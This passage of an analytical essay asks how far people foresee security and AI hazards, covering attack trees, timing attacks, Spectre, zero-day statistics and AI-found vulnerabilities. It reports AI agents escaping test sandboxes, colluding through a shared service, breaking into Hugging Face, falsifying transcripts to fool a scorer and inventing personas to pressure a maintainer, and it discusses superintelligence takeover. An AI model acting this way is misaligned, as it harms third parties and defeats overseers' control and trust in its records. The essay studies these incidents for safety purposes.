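| Denial of service | Somebody floods the site with traffic so that nobody can use it |
| Elevation of privilege | A patient's account gains the powers of a staff account |

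To get from kinds of harm to methods, engineers can draw an attack tree, a technique that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in the same year. The attacker's goal is the root of the tree, and the branches are ways to reach it. Suppose the goal is to read one patient's results, and the clinic guesses what each way would cost the attacker:

- trick the patient into revealing the password: $50;
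- bribe a receptionist: $5,000;
- steal a backup disk for $1,000 *and* buy its encryption key from a technician for $3,000: $4,000 in total;
- buy a secret flaw in the website's software: $50,000.

The attacker needs only one branch to succeed, so the results are only as safe as the cheapest branch, which costs $50. If the clinic makes patients confirm each login on their phones, tricking them might cost $6,000. The backup disk would then be the cheapest route, so the clinic should next spend money on protecting it.

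But suppose nobody thought of the printer in the corridor, where staff leave results lying about. Taking those results costs an attacker nothing. Adding a forgotten branch to the tree can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it, so omissions can only make the clinic look safer than it is. STRIDE did cover the printer, under information disclosure, but this didn't prompt anyone to move it.

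### Proofs that stay valid while the system fails

A proof can cover every attack of a certain description without naming any of them, which seems to get around the problem of missing branches. Cryptographers often prove that anyone who could break a cipher could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. But they have to specify in the proof what the attacker can see, which is typically the encrypted messages and perhaps some decrypted ones.

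Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker who measured how long a computation took could learn much more. RSA, a widely used encryption method, decrypts a message by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a large number. A common method goes through the binary digits of the secret power in order. For each digit, the computer squares its running result, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies by the message. A secret power of 1011 therefore takes four squarings and three multiplications, while 1000 takes four squarings and only one multiplication.

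The total time reveals only roughly how many 1s the secret contains. To find their positions, the attacker uses the fact that multiplying takes slightly longer with some numbers than with others. He times the decryption of many messages whose encrypted form he has seen. Then he guesses the next digit, works out which messages should have been slow if the guess is right, and checks whether they were. A secret of 1,000 binary digits has 2^1,000 possible values, far too many to try, but this procedure needs only about 1,000 choices between 0 and 1.

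Kocher's attack exploited the false assumption that attackers learn nothing from how long the computer takes, without solving the hard mathematical problem. *Announce* (1995), the message in which he publicised the attack, warned that quite a few existing products were potentially at risk. Programmers can stop the attack by mixing a random number into each message before decryption and removing its effect afterwards, so that the attacker cannot predict which messages will be slow.

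Spectre, an attack that Kocher and others published in January 2018, broke programmers' assumption that the work a processor discards leaves no trace. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work. But the discarded work leaves some data in the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can find out which data by timing how long it takes to read each piece.

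Suppose a program checks that a requested item number lies between 1 and 100, fetches that item, and uses it to decide what to load next. An attacker requests valid items until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then requests item 5,000, where the program keeps a password. Before the check finishes, the processor fetches the first letter of the password and loads something that depends on it. The check then fails and the processor discards its results, but the attacker can work out the letter from the cache's contents.

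Somebody could have correctly proved that this program never reveals the password on the idealised processor that programmers had in mind. But real processors had guessed ahead in this way for about two decades, and researchers knew before 2018 that caches could leak secrets through timing. The industry had therefore missed a foreseeable kind of leak, which used a method well within human understanding.

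### When the designer cannot break the design

Bruce Schneier observes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they can't break themselves. The hard part is creating one that nobody else can break, even after years of analysis. He objects to designers using their own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is strong. That failure might just mean that the designer isn't very good at breaking ciphers.

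A reader's comment below the post gives an example from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann devised a scheme that he thought even a well-funded government agency couldn't crack. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking.

The description of the system can also be wrong. Schneier on Security's *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* warns that practical cryptography rarely fails because of its mathematics, and that the flaw can be anywhere, including in the threat model. The encryption in Netscape, an early web browser, failed because of a bug in its random number generator.

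When people can't think of anything to add to their own hazard list, this is weak evidence that the list is complete. Cryptographers deal with this problem by publishing their algorithms and inviting other experts to attack them for years.

### How often is a real attack new in kind?

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has released a patch. The maker is by definition unprepared for it, so zero-days are a good place to look for surprises. Researchers at Google have studied how surprising they are.

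Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that 25 percent of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws already public. Maddie Stone (2022), of the same team, found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days known from the first half of 2022 were variants of already patched flaws, and four were variants of zero-days from 2021. For all of 2022, 17 of 41 zero-days were variants, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. Google (2023) names variants as one of two main reasons for that year's unusually high total, along with greater openness from vendors.

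In these cases, human attackers found the nearest unblocked strategy. Often the software's maker had blocked one attacker's route but had not fixed the underlying flaw. Stone thinks more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in her sample.

A new flaw can also belong to an old class without being a variant of any particular earlier flaw. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025. Roughly 35 percent were memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. The Morris worm used a flaw of this class to spread across the early internet in 1988. They also describe other familiar classes, including commands inserted through input fields, faulty login checks and insecurely designed features. They suggest that one Android flaw may belong to a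 class new to the public, but they had seen attackers take the same route before, using related flaws.

Attacks that are new in kind seem to be rare, but they may be undercounted for two reasons. People count only the attacks they detect, and they probably detect familiar ones more easily. The classes used to sort attacks are also very broad. A "design flaw" can be almost any case in which a program does what its designers intended but is unsafe, so an original attack could still fall into an existing class. Charrier and colleagues note that such flaws are harder for makers to detect because the software is working as designed.

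### What AI systems found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it released only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model mostly found familiar kinds of mistake, although this was a good opportunity to see whether more capable systems find kinds of flaw that people have never imagined.

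*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash a machine over the network by sending a number that OpenBSD judged to be both lower than one value and higher than a second, larger value. OpenBSD compared the numbers by subtracting them in 32 bits, which gives the wrong answer when they are about two billion apart, and nothing stopped the attacker from choosing a number that far away. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems.

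For 17 years, a much cruder flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, let anyone on the internet take over certain servers. The program copied up to 400 bytes into a space that held 96. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers had tested heavily by feeding it random files.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that an AI model found 271 flaws in the Firefox web browser. Mozilla hadn't seen any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a sample of flaws from its AI-assisted search, including one that was 15 years old and one that was 20. People could have foreseen these hazards, in the sense that the knowledge needed to find them existed all along, but nobody had looked in the right place with enough patience.

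The way people ran these searches partly explains the lack of new classes. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety flaws, in part because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. No such tool would exist for a flaw of an unknown class, so a reviewer might dismiss the report as a false alarm. Securin, which sells security services, calculates in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* that memory corruption and related faults make up 50.1 percent of the weaknesses found with AI, compared with 18.4 percent of all those published in 2026. Securin takes this to mean that AI systems are not just faster humans, but it could equally mean that people used them on code written in languages where such faults are common. Mythos Preview also found other flaws, such as ways to log in without a password, but these are harder to verify.

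Most of the findings also remain unchecked, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by late May, Anthropic's programme had produced 6,202 apparently serious findings in open-source software, and reviewers had confirmed 1,726 as real, 1,094 of them serious. The unchecked findings could include something strange.

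Mozilla doubts that future models will discover kinds of flaws that people can't comprehend. Its engineers build Firefox in modules so that humans can reason about whether it is correct, which makes the browser complex but not *arbitrarily* complex. Mozilla adds that this could change if AI systems write more of the code and people can no longer follow it. The argument is reasonable for Firefox's own code, but Spectre also worked against browsers by exploiting a fault in the processor, which Mozilla didn't design. Mozilla also judged Mythos Preview to be about as good as the best human researchers, so the model's results are weak evidence of what a far better searcher would find.

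Mozilla hopes that defenders can now find all the flaws in their software, since the number is finite. That would show that listing dangers can work, at least within a single program, but it would take a lot of effort. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with a normal 20 to 30 a month the year before, and more than 100 people contributed code. AI systems can help with repairs, though not yet reliably. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, gave AI agents software to repair without telling them what was wrong or how many places needed fixing. The best agent succeeded on 67 percent of the tasks on the first try. According to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), whether AI is better at attack or repair depends on the system, the software and the type of weakness.

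### Defences that don't need a list of attacks

Marcus Ranum, who wrote firewall software in the 1990s, thinks trying to list every danger was a mistake from the start. His September 2005 essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, calls it "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He argues that it would be much easier to list the 30 and let nothing else run, which would also stop newly written viruses.

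Ranum's list of 30 programs is an allowlist, and security engineers call the underlying policy default deny. He once persuaded a client with a banking website to use it. The client had wanted to recognise known attacks and divert them, but Ranum had the site accept only requests that matched a complete list of correct addresses and send everything else to a locked-down server. He says the site held up quite well over time.

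He also used the idea to detect trouble. The first version of his software for reading system logs searched for signs of known problems. The second threw away every entry he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest. It turned up errors he would never have thought to look for. This is evidence that people can notice a surprise without foreseeing it, provided they know what normal looks like.

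Allowing only approved programs to run is a burden. A large company may use thousands of programs, which change with every update, and an employee who needs a new one has to wait for approval. When executives object that their networks are too complicated for anyone to know every program in use, Ranum asks how they can call themselves chief technology officers, but his reply doesn't reduce the burden. The policy also doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program such as Firefox, which would be on almost everyone's list.

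Security engineers therefore combine default deny with other measures that don't depend on knowing the attack. None of them is free.

| Defence | How it works | Costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Default deny | Only listed programs, connections or requests get through | New legitimate uses have to wait; attackers can exploit something on the list |
| Least privilege | Each person or program gets only the access that the job requires | Somebody has to work out what each job requires; an intruder who takes over a program gets its access |
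| Memory-safe languages | The programming language prevents most stray reads and writes | Rewriting old software takes years; other kinds of flaw remain |
| Isolation | Each program runs in a sealed compartment, or sandbox, so that a break-in stays there | Programs need more memory and run more slowly; the walls can have gaps |
| Detection and recovery | Operators notice odd behaviour, cut off the intruder and restore the data from backups | False alarms take up staff time; some harm is irreversible |

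Mozilla has moved part of Firefox to Rust, a memory-safe language, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code. Even programs written in memory-safe languages sometimes have to handle memory directly, and the language doesn't protect those parts. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such part of a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart. Attackers similarly go around sandboxes. Charrier and colleagues found that the browser sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 all exploited the operating system or the hardware, not the sandbox's general design.

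Some of these measures did very well against AI systems, though. Objects in JavaScript, the language of web pages, inherit their standard behaviour from shared templates. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the templates used by the browser's most privileged part. Mozilla froze these templates by default, so that nobody could alter them, rather than fixing each case separately. The records of its later searches with AI models show many attempts to escape by this route, and the change defeated all of them without Mozilla's engineers having to predict any.

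Carlini and colleagues ran several thousand searches of the Linux core. The model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but Linux's layers of defence also kept it from turning any of them into a working attack from outside. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it could gain complete control by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws.

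### How far does the comparison go?

The problem of a hostile AI system is closer to computer security than to ordinary safety engineering. Schneier on Security's *Security in the Real World* explains that safety engineers prepare for random faults, while security engineers face an adversary who repeatedly makes exactly the wrong thing fail at the wrong time. AI agents have sometimes been such adversaries already, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

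Human attackers are creative, but they are no smarter than the defenders. Both sides read the same research and use the same tools, and a company can hire people as skilled as its attackers to look for weaknesses. This is why years of public analysis are decent evidence that a cipher is strong. Against a superhuman system, the best experts might all miss the same attack, so the record of computer security probably makes foresight look easier than it would be.

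Defenders in computer security also control the software they protect. Mozilla could freeze the templates because it writes Firefox, and a software maker can send a repair to every user within days. Nobody can repair human psychology or a country's politics this way. Defences that don't rely on a list of known attacks will carry over best where people build the system's surroundings and can still change them.

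The greatest difference from superhuman AI is that defenders in computer security can usually recover from a successful attack. Each of the 90 zero-days counted in 2025 worked against someone before a patch existed, but the victims mostly recovered and the software makers learned what to fix. If a defence stops each serious attempt with 99 percent probability, independently of the others, its chance of stopping 90 in a row is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 percent, so at least one will probably succeed. A bank can tolerate that failure rate, but it would be far too high if a single success were catastrophic and the damage irreparable.

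Security engineers have also relied on attackers having limited time and money. Mozilla says it used to think eliminating exploits entirely was unrealistic, so it aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Carlini and colleagues expect this to work less well against AI systems, which get through tedious steps quickly, and they put more trust in barriers that make an attack impossible. One of their examples is that Linux places its core at a random location in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where it is. This is an odd example, because Mythos Preview got past this barrier by using a second flaw to locate the core.

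## Were the surprising acts of AI systems foreseen by anyone?

AI systems have already surprised the people who built and tested them, in a few recent cases by attacking real companies. We can use these surprises to test how far people can foresee such hazards, by comparing what the designers assumed with what the system did and then looking for anyone who had predicted it. If somebody had described the kind of harm in advance, then that kind of harm was foreseeable, even if nobody was ready for it.

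### Genies in the laboratory

An early collection of such surprises comes from digital evolution, the trial-and-selection method behind the evolved radio. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for stories and chose 32 of the 90 submitted. In some, the score rewarded something the researcher didn't want. For example, if a simulated robot is scored on how far it gets before it falls, a very tall robot might do well by toppling forward without taking a step. In others, designs exploited unknown bugs, exceeded the researchers' expectations or resembled solutions found in nature.

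Lehman and colleagues call the collection a "greatest hits", so we can't use it to estimate how often such surprises happen. But it shows that the general pattern was well known by 2018. They compared it to stories about a genie who grants wishes too literally. A reader of these anecdotes could have predicted that more capable systems would also find unintended ways to score well, though probably not that they would attack another company to do it.

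### Predictions made before July 2026

In a paper on the goals that AI systems would tend to develop, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) began with the example of a chess-playing robot. He wrote that without special precautions, the robot "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". It would also resist being turned off and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), he expected such systems to acquire information by "trading, spying, breaking in".

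Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objected that existing AI systems had no goals of their own, because programmers defined both the procedure and the options it searched. This is a reasonable description of a chess program but a poor one of an agent that can run commands on a networked computer.

By 2026 the predictions were more specific. In February and March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness to "increase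 substantially in the coming months". METR also flagged a risk of "collusion", according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the campaign newsletter Secure AI Now.

METR also lists earlier incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which gives a baseline for judging what was new in July. In 25 of these incidents, an agent knowingly went beyond its task and took some step to conceal this. None of these agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence.

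### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer security tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It proves that it has succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) reports that it ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access and assumed that each would work alone. However, the agents shared a service for installing software.

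OpenAI later allowed two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another and used the shared service as a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own commands on its live systems and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

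Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, and OpenAI gave much the same explanation in August. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. This explanation is more convincing, since agents that could already produce the flags would have had little use for stolen answers.

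The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent that handed in its flag would have received the points. Vinge's principle doesn't explain this surprise, because anyone who knew how OpenAI scored the tasks could have found the best way to cheat. The attack was hard to predict partly because the agents had made this mistake.

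In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that she badly misjudged the incident even after OpenAI announced it. She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, or perhaps several subagents of a single agent. She had read that agents were leaving notes for each other but thought this might be a garbled report of something routine. She had also assumed that they wanted the answer keys. She knew the kind of harm and roughly how it had happened, but was wrong about the scale, the communication and the motive.

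Cotra was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and that many tried to falsify the records of their actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found commands that differed from the ones the agent had appeared to run. These were small tests, meant to help fool the scorer rather than human readers. Still, nothing on METR's earlier list of incidents went this far. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs seen by its graders or monitors, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts the investigators received.

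### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI had plenty of warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own report gives the dates:

- **8 May:** An agent in training couldn't open a file it needed and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet.
- **12–13 May:** Another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to write their own.
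- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet. Around this time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.
- **26–27 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the software service. Staff investigated an alert and found that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop.
- **4–5 July:** The service stopped working under the agents' heavy use. Staff discovered the intrusion and took it offline.
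- **7 July:** After some repairs, OpenAI resumed its security tests.

On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages in the same service. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, because the repairs had restricted what the agents could do with the service but hadn't removed their reason to use it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realised the significance of the message board. Some people at the company had therefore seen much of the method before the attack but hadn't told the people who needed to know.

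OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", involving impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, but all three factors were known. ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, and its staff had seen the messages. The factors also weren't independent, because a persistent agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for help. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22 percent of the 898 tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

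After the attack, OpenAI searched its records of the main model's training and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which encouraged more. OpenAI could have discovered this trend if it had run the same search before July.

### Tests connected to the real internet

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had assumed, and told the models, that the test machines had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

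The models used basic, well-known techniques, and Anthropic had asked them to attack computers. In one run, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The model had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. So in this case the system that caused the harm had foreseen it, and was wrong only in thinking it was in a simulation.

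Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give its models the right goals. This is fair for most of the incidents, but less so for those involving Opus 4.7, an older model. In four runs, it recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

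The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted one security challenge. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

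That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also posted public offers to collaborate with other agents working on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI is still unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

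AISI says it didn't expect agents to use their internet access against real people, and that their behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated. It had accepted the risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. But it also says this sort of deception in pursuit of a goal had until recently been "largely theoretical", which means that theorists had thought of it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, had been calling such acts "genie behavior", the same comparison that Lehman and colleagues made in 2018. People had used similar methods too. In a case discovered in 2024, fake identities pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, to share control with an attacker.

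### How the cases score

| Case | What the testers assumed | Did anyone foresee the act? | The method? | The kind of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents would work alone, without internet access | No | In part: agents had already exchanged notes and broken into the software service, but nobody seems to have predicted a joint attack by hundreds | Yes, break-ins by 2008 |
| Anthropic's three breaches | The machines had no internet access | No | Yes, ordinary attack techniques | Yes |
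| AISI's tests | Agents would use the internet only to get tools | No | In part: people had used similar deception, but AISI had never seen an agent try it on real people | Yes |

All three organisations also showed the lowest level of foresight, which is simply to expect a surprise. Anthropic points out that developers test a model before release because they don't yet know what it can do.

There are five cases if Anthropic's breaches are counted separately. None involved a new kind of harm, since people had long worried about computer break-ins, data theft and deception. Two involved partly new methods, and in the other three the testers were unprepared for familiar attacks.

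These proportions come from a small sample and depend on how broadly we describe the harm. For example, a secret campaign by hundreds of agents could count as a new kind of harm rather than an unusually large break-in, though METR had warned in May about groups of agents operating without permission. The sample also includes only detected incidents. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had attacked, and neither had noticed the attack.

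### Allowing for hindsight

Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. They ask readers to be lenient with researchers who failed to anticipate something that now looks obvious.

The same bias can make an old prediction look better than it was. Anyone who searches for warnings after a break-in will find Omohundro's sentence about breaking into other machines and may overlook predictions that haven't come true. In his 2013 post, he also wrote that systems would be motivated to take resources by manipulation, theft, domination or murder. A longer list like this is more likely to include something that happens. He gave no date in these passages, so he deserves credit for foreseeing the kind of harm but not its timing. The objections in 2018 at least show that his view was not common knowledge that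 everyone later forgot.

A company whose agents have broken into another business also has an interest in calling the events unexpected, much as the Post Office did after the manhole explosion, because surprise can serve as an excuse. Records made before the event are better evidence than either side's memory. METR's May report shows that experts expected unauthorised groups of agents, and OpenAI's June alert shows that staff had already found agents using a message board during the same test.

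In August 2026, Cotra made a testable forecast that within six months agents would probably be able to establish a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. Some readers doubted her broader suggestion that this could eventually lead to a takeover, but it will be hard to claim afterwards that nobody had thought of it.

### Expert hackers, but not superhuman ones

None of the agents in these cases was broadly superhuman. They were very good at attacking computers, but the agents at OpenAI misunderstood their own test and sometimes clashed over shared equipment. A human maintainer saw through the agent in AISI's test. The investigators could explain most of what happened, although they had to rely on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. The amount of activity hindered their understanding more than any single idea the agents had.

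These cases therefore don't show whether people could foresee the kinds of harm that a much smarter system might cause. They are better evidence that people can foresee a hazard and still fail to prevent it. The July incident involved unauthorised network activity, which was already among the risks that OpenAI's controls were supposed to prevent.

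## Does the argument assume too much about intelligence?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were expert hackers, but investigators could explain most of what they had done. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much more intelligent system to be far harder to follow. In "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of their 2025 book, they argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity using methods that nobody could name in advance and that might depend on science nobody yet understands.

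*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a comparison between a conflict with superhuman AI and a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. An officer in 1825 who knew that his enemy came from the future could have expected better guns, but hardly radar, since nobody knew then that radio waves existed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, and that an AI system could copy itself in minutes. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think even a system about as bright as a "moderately genius human" would win against humanity. They consider predicting how it would win a "hard call" but predicting the result an easy one, as in a game against the chess engine Stockfish, where a player can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them.

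The chapter combines two claims. The existence claim is that a superintelligence would have harmful, workable strategies that nobody has listed. The victory claim is that at least one of these would defeat humanity, whatever people did to stop it. The existence claim alone, if true, makes any threat model that lists strategies incomplete, but most critics of the book argue against the victory claim.

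### Feats beyond any mind

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson use chaos theory to argue against this idea in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023). In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so forecasts soon become useless.

Even a superintelligence could forecast the weather only a limited time ahead, because errors in the initial measurements grow, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reducing them to zero. Suppose the error doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast will be useful for about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately would add only ten more days, and a further ten would require measurements a million times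 better than the original ones. These numbers are invented, but real forecasts do become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

People can therefore rule out some feats. No system could carry out a plan that depended on knowing a year ahead whether it would rain on a particular afternoon. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos also makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole.

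Readers of the essay replied that an agent can steer events without predicting them in detail. An expert pinball player can't say where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it in the parts of the table where the flippers control it. People similarly cope with unpredictable weather by building roofs.

This kind of steering requires repeated contact, though, and opponents can push back. One reader suggested that if human minds are chaotic enough, a nature retreat might free someone from the influence of a weakly superhuman system. But the reader also thought that chaos limits what an AI system can be aimed at much more than it limits destruction, since someone can smash a table of crockery by tipping it over without predicting where each piece will land.

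Missing data also limits every mind. In 2008 Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third video frame of a falling apple. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI objected that three frames of passive observation are not enough to conclude much of anything. The reader is right about that, because any three heights measured at equal intervals fit a constant acceleration exactly. The system couldn't tell from them whether the acceleration was constant, let alone whether Einstein's theory is better than Newton's. Yudkowsky claimed only that the system would think of the theory, which is much less useful than knowing it is true.

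His parable "That Alien Message" suggests that more can be learned from little data. In Frost's version, *That Alien Message: The Animation*, humans discover that they live in a simulation run by slower, less intelligent aliens, study the aliens' messages for millions of subjective years, and eventually escape. The story is persuasive about how much people overlook in the data they already have, but less so about facts that left no trace in the data, such as a password that someone has memorised and never typed.

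Chaos and missing data therefore refute the existence claim only for strategies that need very long forecasts or unavailable facts. Most of the strategies people worry about, such as breaking into a server, need neither. Because of chaos, the people writing the list may also be unable to predict the effects of an AI system's actions, even when they know exactly what it did.

### Waiting for the experiment

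In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy Lee accepts that AI systems will probably become more intelligent than people, but doubts that this would make them powerful enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. They describe trees as self-replicating factories and expect the system to build self-replicating factories of its own.

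Lee thinks this conflicts with another part of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of natural selection, "no matter how clever you are". If some living systems are that complex, a superintelligence will also have to learn about them by experiment, which is slow. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because designing one organism that works is easier than predicting which organisms evolution will produce. An engineer can avoid the parts of biology that are hardest to predict and leave a wide margin for error.

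Experiments would still slow the system down. A project might take people ten months of thinking and two months of testing. A system that thinks 1,000 times faster than people would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the tests would still take two months, so the whole project would go only six times faster.

The system might also need fewer tests. In a discussion with readers of Understanding AI, Lee argued that every simulation of a rocket launch leaves something out, and that only a physical test can show whether the omission matters. A supplier might also have sent a part that differs from the one in the simulation. One reader replied that engineers simulate a skyscraper and get it right the first time, rather than building one after another until one stands up. Both are right about their own cases. Engineers can trust simulations of skyscrapers because they have long experience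 with steel and concrete, but nobody has comparable experience with artificial self-replicating factories.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, design its technology to tolerate remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could speed up the work a lot but doubts that it would make such factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people.

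Experiments in AI research are mostly computer runs, so the supply of chips limits them. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that there is a good chance this limit would slow self-improving AI systems only late in the process. If so, the systems could become more intelligent before they faced the delays Lee expects in biology.

A lack of resources is a further obstacle for a hostile AI system. Chess players start with equal pieces, but the system would start with far less than governments and large companies have. Handicap chess shows how much extra pieces can help the weaker player. Lee observes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power. Roosevelt and Churchill remained in charge because only governments could supply the uranium plants and intercept the messages.

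This example is less reassuring than it looks. Fermi and Turing wanted the Allies to win, so their story doesn't show what would have happened if they had secretly worked against their leaders. They also couldn't make thousands of copies of themselves, as an AI system might. And an AI system may be able to get resources from willing donors. AI Frontiers mentions a language model with an account on X that asked for money to rent a server and, after donations from its audience, held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency by September 2025.

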